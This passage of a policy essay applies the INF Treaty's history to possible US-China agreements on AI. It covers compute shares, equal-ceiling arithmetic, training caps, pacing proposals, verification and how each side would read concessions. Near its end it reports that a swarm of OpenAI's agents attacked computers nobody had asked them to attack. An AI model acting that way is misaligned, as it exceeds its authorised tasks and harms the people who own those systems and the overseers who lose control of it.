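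The Russian violation is weak evidence of what Gorbachev intended, because it came more than twenty years after the Soviet Union had disappeared, under a leader who had no part in the treaty. People who distrusted the bargain in 1987 might still feel vindicated. The violation is better evidence of why inspection mattered. By the time Russia tested the banned cruise missile, the right to inspect had lapsed, and the Americans had to rely on intelligence they could not fully publish.

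It is harder to say whether the unequal terms helped to destroy the treaty. Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that their neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not, but this complaint was about who belonged to the treaty, not how many missiles Moscow had destroyed. Resentment of the later bargains is easier to trace. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in the years before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 Moscow insisted that any new strategic agreement also cover missile defence, space weapons and accurate conventional missiles. Cameron suggests that one can see this as an attempt to recover what Gorbachev gave away in START. Russia could not recover the missiles he gave up in the INF Treaty and had to design new ones.

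## What equal limits would cost the leading state in AI

Soviet negotiators complained in 1987 that equal limits on strategic weapons would require cuts only from their side. In an AI treaty, the United States would have that complaint. It has more than China of almost everything such a treaty might limit, so an equal limit would require it to give up more. How much more depends on whether the treaty limits compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), chip production or the models' abilities.

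The United States has a very large lead in compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also counted chips by owner and found that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Both figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data it uses as lower bounds because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

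The gap is wider still in new chips. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would supply the same computing power on paper. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, 880,000. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is roughly one-seventh as powerful. American export controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The American lead is vulnerable, however, because a single company in Taiwan makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford University's institute HAI (2026).

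The lead in models is much smaller. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* put the gap at six to eight months. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought it might reach nine. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that the gap in performance had shrunk to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That is compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

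The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its lead in models is well under a year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes this partly to Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad and partly to distillation, in which they send hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to a rival's model and train their own on the answers. A limit on compute would reduce the United States' largest advantage, but it is less clear how much its lead in models would shrink as a result.

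### The arithmetic of an equal ceiling

If the leader has A, the follower has B, and both must come down to a ceiling C below B, the leader gives up A − C and the follower gives up B − C. The leader therefore always gives up A − B more than the follower. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States because it started with 1,000 more. If C lies between A and B, the follower gives up nothing and may build up to the ceiling. The START limit on heavy missiles was of this kind, since the United States had none.

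Current figures show how large the difference would be for AI. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's national shares to that total gives the United States 12.3 million and China 1.7 million. The Chinese figure is plausible because Epoch AI separately estimates that China has about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of its total, which implies a total of about two million. Nvidia's expected shipments this year already make the world total out of date, but the comparison depends mainly on the shares. The table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents.

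| Rule | United States gives up | China gives up | What each has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1 million | 11.3 | 0.7 | 1 each |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million | 7.3 | 0 | US 5, China 1.7 with room to grow |
| Cut of 50 per cent | 6.15 | 0.85 | US 6.15, China 0.85 |
| Freeze for one year | None now, but 18.5 in growth | None now, but 2.6 in growth | US 12.3, China 1.7 |
| Complete halt of all AI compute | 12.3 | 1.7 | Nothing |

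Under the lower ceiling, the United States would lose 92 per cent of its compute and China 41 per cent. Under the higher one, China would lose none of its compute and could almost triple its stock. If China expected to grow past five million, it would still be giving up future growth, but that growth depends on a struggling chip industry.

An equal percentage cut would take seven times as much computing power from the United States as from China but still leave it with seven times as much as China has, so the leader would prefer this to an equal limit. The leader would do even better if both sides gave up the same amount, as Moscow proposed for missiles in 1983, when it had more of them. If each country gave up 1.7 million H100-equivalents, China would have none and the United States would have 10.6 million.

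Under a freeze, each side gives up whatever computing power it would have added. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the figures in the table are based on both countries' stocks growing at that rate. A freeze would hold the American lead at 10.6 million, when it would otherwise grow to about 26.5 million in a year. If China's share is shrinking, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a freeze is a better deal for China than the present numbers imply.

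The last row is the nearest equivalent to the INF Treaty, but even advocates of a halt do not propose switching off every AI chip. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, until researchers can justify confidence that continuing is safe. They think this could take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to lead to human extinction by default. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so a halt on frontier work would leave many chips in use.

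A halt that covered only development would freeze capabilities and leave the United States about seven months ahead. Barnett and Scher's version also covers deployment, so both countries would lose the use of their best models. The United States would lose more because its models are better.

### What the leader could concede

Published proposals focus more on limiting what governments and companies may do with their chips than on limiting how many they may own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute anyone may use to train a single AI. The cap applies equally to both sides but mainly restricts the one with the largest data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch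 AI ranks as the world's largest. If the cap were set at the compute Horinger could supply in a given time, Huawei could carry on there as before, while Colossus 2 could use only 7 per cent of its chips for a training run of the same length.

Even so, the United States would give up less under a cap on training than under a cap on its stock of chips. Its companies could use the remaining chips for other training runs, experiments and serving customers. The cap on training would also have to cover chips outside China. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

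Finke focuses mainly on how such an agreement would end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising the cap. An earlier proposal by Scher and colleagues, from which he takes the idea of the cap, would require an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work. Finke would also let any signatory leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the limit. Since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, the signatories would have time to stay ahead. This clause makes the concession easier for the leader, but the follower would have the same right to leave.

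A waiting period would limit the pace of development more directly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, worries that AI models are helping to build their successors faster than people can learn to control them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his proposals include a legal "speed limit" on this process. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

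The proposed law would be a substantial concession relative to the American lead, although Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the offer as hopelessly inadequate, like slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. The lead is seven months, or about 213 days. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and China did not wait, three waits of 90 days or four of 60 would use up the whole lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

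American legislation would bind only companies under American law, so it would be a unilateral concession unless China passed a similar rule. A treaty might not make the concession mutual either. Anthropic's promise applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and by Epoch AI's index only American models have done so since 2023. A treaty with the same wording would therefore restrict only the United States, even though its terms would be the same for both states.

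Relaxing chip export controls would be a unilateral concession, since China has no matching control to lift. The United States would keep its own compute and let China have more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, with more memory. In the example above, the sale would raise China's stock from 1.7 million to 4.7 million and reduce the American advantage from seven-to-one to less than three-to-one. Few of the other concessions would change the balance so quickly, and the United States could not take the chips back.

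Inspection of data centres would bind both countries if both opened their sites. One company has already adopted a version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like its own employees have, and compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators are to check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents and help judge whether its models and training methods are safe. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and calls this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

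Admitting inspectors from a rival state would be a far greater concession. The United States has more sites to open and, as long as its models are better, more secrets worth stealing. A Chinese inspector who learned how an American company trained its best model could erode the American lead more than a treaty limit would. But American governments have usually had less to fear from openness than their more secretive rivals have. That was true in the INF talks until Moscow offered more inspection than Washington wanted. Finke also mentions proposals for signatories to jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any signatory could stop the others' work by withholding its key, which would give the trailing state a veto over the leader's data centres.

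The remaining possibility is to renounce a secret state project. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, propose that states instead agree not to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and accept checks that they are complying. The agreement would bind both sides but would require more of the United States. Katzke and Futerman consider it uniquely placed to build superintelligence with its allies, though they think China might also be able to compete. However, the United States would be giving up an option it has not yet used, and could keep its general technological advantage over China.

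Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a state superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That was easier to believe in December 2024 than by September 2026, when Amodei was writing that private companies across the industry had begun to use AI to build better AI. If companies can reach superintelligence through their normal business, a government that renounces a state project gives up very little unless the promise also covers companies.

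### What could play the part of SDI

Moscow held up the INF Treaty for almost two years by demanding limits on SDI, and it got the treaty only after dropping that demand. Chip export controls could similarly block an AI agreement. China has an obvious reason to ask for their removal before it accepts other limits, and an American president would find it hard to agree. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Donald Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two presidents met in September. Members of both parties also support a bill to protect the controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

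But the export controls would be harder to set aside than SDI was. SDI was a distant threat, while the controls already limit what Huawei can make, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Missile defences in space were also a separate matter from missiles in Europe, whereas a cap on training would regulate chips. If the United States relaxed the controls, China would have more compute for inspectors to monitor. If both countries accepted a low cap, the United States would have less reason to withhold chips and China less reason to want them. A negotiator might therefore do better to trade relaxed controls for a cap than to negotiate the two separately.

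If either side did delink the controls from a treaty, the precedent suggests that it would be Beijing, since it would be the side making the demand. Chinese officials might come to think as little of the controls as Gorbachev's scientists did of SDI. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI also notes that current American rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in foreign data centres. A government that can get round the controls has less reason to delay a treaty over them. Cutting China off from American computing power, as McGuire wants, would slow Chinese companies but would also give Beijing a stronger reason to keep the controls tied to a treaty.

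Washington might create a link of its own by refusing to limit American training while Chinese companies are copying the results. American laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese companies of distillation on a massive scale, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has called it "IP theft". A demand that the copying stop would be hard to satisfy, because a company collecting training data may send a model the same kinds of questions as an ordinary customer.

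Amodei's plan would keep chips out of the bargain from the start, calling for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It praises the White House for taking steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The two governments could make progress on this small matter while Washington was still arguing over chips. But a hotline requires the leader to give up almost nothing, and its existence is little evidence that China would accept a cap on training without better access to chips.

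### What inspectors could count

The INF Treaty worked partly because inspectors could measure what it banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal whether an AI system is going to cause harm. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

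A limit on compute avoids some of this difficulty, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre partly from satellite images and the size of its cooling equipment. Chip production is also concentrated, so inspectors could watch a few factories, as they did under the INF Treaty. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, so Washington and Beijing would have to include it in any arrangement, which would raise the long-running dispute over its status.

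Outsiders have had less success in counting chips once they leave the factory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The upper figure is almost as large as China's total stock in the example above. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Inspectors with a right of entry would do better than analysts reading customs records, but they would still have to find the sites and learn what the chips were being used for, since a data centre can be used to train a new model one week and run models for customers the next.

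Even a perfectly enforced cap on compute would not stop progress. Finke points out that developers would keep improving their data and algorithms, and could get better models from the same amount of training. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because its developers selected their training data better. A cap would become less restrictive each year unless the signatories kept lowering it. It might also help the side with better algorithms, which inspectors could not count.

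Models can also spread beyond the reach of any treaty. In July 2026, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Since January, the best models released this way have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The owner of a closed model could delete it under supervision, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained.

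Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who had judged the INF Treaty very differently in 1987, wrote together about AI arms control in 2023. Fujimoto and Benz summarize three differences that Kissinger and Allison found between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead the development of AI, it is digital and needs less physical infrastructure, and it changes much faster. The growth of huge data centres has weakened the second point. The first is stronger than ever, because five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. A government that promised to limit that compute would have to make these companies comply.

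The speed of growth may be the most awkward of the three for an equal ceiling. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, which is unlikely, compute would grow more than 1,000-fold during a negotiation as long as the one between Reagan's offer and the INF Treaty. A ceiling set well above the trailing state's compute at the first meeting could be far below it by the last.

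The INF Treaty left know-how in place, as a cap on AI training would, but Russia had to develop a new missile before it could field a banned type again. A company under a training cap would keep its chips and could exceed the cap as soon as its government allowed it. The leading state would therefore give up less than the Soviet Union did when it destroyed its SS-20s, and the trailing state would have less assurance that the concession would last.

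## Whether the leading state in AI should concede more, and how a rival would read it

If the United States accepted equal limits on AI, it would give up more than China, and China could not be sure that the concession would last. Americans began to dispute publicly whether their country should slow down at all in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Donald Trump played the idea down the next day. Some Americans regard the lead in AI as their country's best protection. Others would give up part of it for an agreement they could verify, and a few would slow down before China had agreed to anything.

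### The case for keeping the lead

Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help deal with the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

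Trump has since softened a little, saying in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he was warning against robust regulation again, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). His condition leaves room for safety rules at home, but an equal ceiling on compute would be hard to reconcile with it, because the ceiling would remove the largest American advantage.

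Defenders of export controls make a more detailed case. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon allow governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and could alter the balance of power.

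That argument concerns what China might do with powerful AI. It does not support what Trump's remark implied, that a lead protects people from AI its own developers cannot control. A lead helps with that danger only if the leader uses some of it to go more slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled this out, saying that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves.

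Critics also question what the lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities Americans mean by it, and notes that a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to build a fleet of drones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach something like human-level AI will win outright. People who believe this will consider almost any concession too dangerous.

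### Slowing down only if China does too

Amodei shares much of this view of China. In the passage that Bauschard quotes and criticizes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety. The same fraction of the present seven-month lead would be about 53 days, which is shorter than any one of the 60-to-90-day waits he now wants the law to require. Either he has become willing to risk more of the lead, or he expects each wait to shorten it by less than the wait's full length.

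Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments third in his September plan, after outside evaluators and common limits among democracies, though he says the steps need not come in that order. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are compatible, since a freeze that bound China would remove his main objection.

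Amodei's offer resembles the zero option in that it depends on a condition he considers infeasible. Some supporters of the zero option wanted the Soviets to refuse it. Reagan did not, but Soviet officials had only the terms to judge by. There is no sign that Amodei hopes China will refuse, but Chinese officials have the same difficulty judging his intent.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is less committed to either side of the argument. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted more than 1,300 employees of AI companies among its signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its warning that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to help build the technical and political means of slowing down, which do not yet exist, rather than to slow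 down first. IFP proposes using the official American dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits, which would require little of the leader and make later offers easier to test.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman think that states deciding whether to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma instead. Each would prefer that nobody built it, because winning the race could mean losing control of the superintelligence or provoking a war, and each races only because it expects the other to. In Andrew Kydd's terms, both states would then be benign on this question, however hostile they were on others.

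Much depends on whether the two governments face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough to make restraint worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government with the same evidence would see a chance to get ahead, so an agreement would also need penalties for breaking it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China, and they make verification central to it because they assume the two do not trust each other. But neither government could learn from verification what the other would do if it thought it could win.

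### The case for moving first

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's plan too timid. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he values the pause mainly because it might lead to an agreement.

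In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down and later make up for lost time. Parrack sees the real American advantage as having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. (Epoch AI's national shares imply about seven times.) As AI takes over more of the research, the extra chips would let the United States run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack considers several ways this might fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or export controls breaking down.

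On a smaller scale, Abu Baker (2026) suggests in a forum post, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could coordinate a slowdown of about a month without endangering the lead or waiting for an international agreement. Leavy (2026) opposes even Amodei's more cautious plan and gives his verdict in the title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Lifland's argument that slowing down would impress China is hard to combine with Parrack's argument that the United States could slow down without giving up much. If the United States gives up almost nothing by pausing, a government bent on dominating China could pause too, and Beijing would learn little from it. To impress China, a pause would have to last long enough to put some of the American lead at risk, and Parrack's readers would then have less reason to accept it.

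Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave an early account of this problem in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish signals by when the sender bears the loss. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break, accept a loss at the outset that it cannot recover, or commit itself to a series of losses over time. It can also accept a loss now that it may be able to reduce later.

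A temporary pause in training belongs in the last group, because a country with many more chips can make up the lost time afterwards. Selling chips to China would give up an advantage the United States could not recover. Admitting foreign inspectors would impose a burden every year, and an American law limiting the speed of development would constrain Washington at least until Congress repealed it. The concessions that American advocates find easiest to recommend are therefore among the least convincing to a sceptical rival.

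### How Beijing reads American offers

Beijing responded in September to a proposed American slowdown, although the proposal came from a company, Anthropic, and not a government. China's commerce ministry called the essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

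Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, accurately noted that Amodei's essay accepts the need for eventual cooperation with China while asking Washington to deny it chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the same charge in its title. Amodei has faced a similar accusation at home. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

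Other Chinese experts went further, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article. They said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop were both trying to contain China. If restraint and competition both count as evidence of the same hostile plan, nothing Americans do about the speed of AI can count as evidence against it. Robert Gates reasoned about Gorbachev in much the same way in 1987.

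Beijing also responded with suspicion when Washington relaxed an export control. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. By the end of the month China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied. Chinese officials may have been protecting Huawei's sales as well as the country's security, but Lutnick's remark had given them good reason not to treat the sale as a friendly gesture.

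This kind of language may do lasting harm. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official will remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the country broke up, a few years after Gorbachev's concessions. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though the study tested the public rather than the officials who negotiate treaties.

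Bauschard raises the more serious possibility that a large lead, which Americans think of as a margin of safety, could convince Chinese leaders that they had to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. If so, reducing the lead would make the United States somewhat safer even if Beijing gave no credit for it.

These public statements are only part of Chinese policy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held official talks on AI around the time of the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety in November. Soviet newspapers would have been a poor guide to what Gorbachev was telling the Politburo, and historians will need internal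 Chinese records to know how Beijing judged Amodei's essay.

### What Washington would make of a Chinese offer

A Chinese call for cooperation is weak evidence of good intentions, because limits on frontier AI would mainly constrain the United States. Trump also has not treated China as eager for limits. At the September summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

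Some Chinese concessions would be more informative. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors could expose smuggled chips. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, so it would lose an advantage abroad if it stopped releasing its best models openly. A government that planned to cheat on a treaty, or to use AI to expand its influence, would probably be reluctant to make either concession.

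China could also trade away its draft export controls of October 2026, which would restrict sales of some Chinese AI technology. But withdrawing a rule that had barely taken effect would be a small sacrifice. Reagan made a similar offer in 1981, when he proposed to cancel missiles that were not yet in Europe.

Many Americans credited U.S. pressure for Gorbachev's concessions, and even a major Chinese concession would get the same explanation. China is behind in chips and under pressure from the United States, so officials who believe in export controls could say that the controls had worked, and would naturally conclude that they should be tightened. Business Standard reports that in November Washington was already moving to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese leader who made concessions in the hope of relief would then have to explain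 to colleagues why the pressure had increased.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

All this assumes that the history of nuclear weapons can teach something about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Critics argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one use. Like Kissinger and Allison, they also mention AI's digital form, the role of companies and the speed of change. They add that people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

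Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. It can supply concepts for describing how rivals behave, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss and show which policies will not transfer. This is a reasonable defence of studying the INF Treaty, but it is not a reason to expect a similar result.

Disagreement about how dangerous AI is may matter most for the INF comparison. In 1987 the two sides disagreed about whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow, but both knew what a nuclear warhead would do to a city. An American president today would have to give up something valuable because of a risk that the same president recently called a hoax, and Chinese officials would have to believe in that risk to accept it as the reason. AI's many civilian uses also make concessions harder. The Soviet economy did not need SS-20s, but a low enough cap on compute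 could slow work in medicine or manufacturing that is unrelated to competition between states.

People can also use nuclear history to argue against concessions. Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO* that Amodei, at Davos in January 2026, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By that comparison, relaxing chip controls would be reckless regardless of what it signalled to China.

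The Baruch Plan of 1946, one of the precedents in Hatz's review, suggests that an American offer would fail if it preserved American dominance. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, and Moscow rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to keep the United States ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that a rival will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. A freeze on AI at present levels would have the same fault as the Baruch Plan, since it would leave the United States with several times as much compute as China.

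### Conceding from strength

The Soviet Union led in INF missiles but was the weaker power overall, so observers could always suspect that Gorbachev had no choice. The United States leads in AI compute and models and is under no comparable pressure from China to give them up, although China's strength in manufacturing makes the overall balance less one-sided than the AI figures suggest. Beijing would find it hard to attribute a real American sacrifice to exhaustion. In the invented Bayes example, a rival's concession was much better evidence of sincerity when the rival, if hostile, would have been strong than when it would have been weak.

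But that result holds only if a strong, hostile state is unlikely to concede. Chinese commentators already think a hostile United States would have a reason to offer a slowdown, since it could pause briefly, keep China short of chips and come out further ahead. Because the United States is in the lead, they wouldn't take the offer as a sign of weakness, but they would still suspect a trick. To answer that suspicion, Washington would have to offer something that an America seeking dominance would refuse. This could be a ceiling low enough to shrink its lead, perhaps together with looser chip controls, but Amodei's plan includes neither.

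A strong state's promise may also be less believable over time. Yoder's argument about rising powers applies here because the American advantage in chips has been growing and would let Washington quickly abandon its restraint. Finke expects that signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless they could shut down each other's AI infrastructure.

Domestic opposition could make an American concession more convincing, at least at first. Bowen found that officials trust signals more when the leader sending them takes a risk at home. A president who had promised to beat China and then limited the largest American companies would be taking such a risk, and Beijing would see it. But the same opposition would make Chinese officials wonder whether the next president would keep the limits, much as Bush's advisers wondered whether Gorbachev would survive.

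A leading state is also less likely to concede. Gorbachev gave up his missiles partly to get rid of the Pershing IIs, and China has nothing similar to withdraw in exchange. Trump's remark about not opening up when you are leading is crude, but most governments in his position have acted as if they agreed. In the START talks, the United States had the advantage and conceded little.

The AI systems themselves may be the best reason for a strong state to change its mind. Amodei wants to slow down largely because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Finke notes that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections when they strongly believed in the danger, and quotes John F. Kennedy's warning that war could put an end to mankind. If an American government stopped because it feared its own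 models, Chinese officials would learn very little about its feelings towards China, but they would get evidence about the models. That evidence would be harder to dismiss as fearmongering if American companies were losing money by acting on it.
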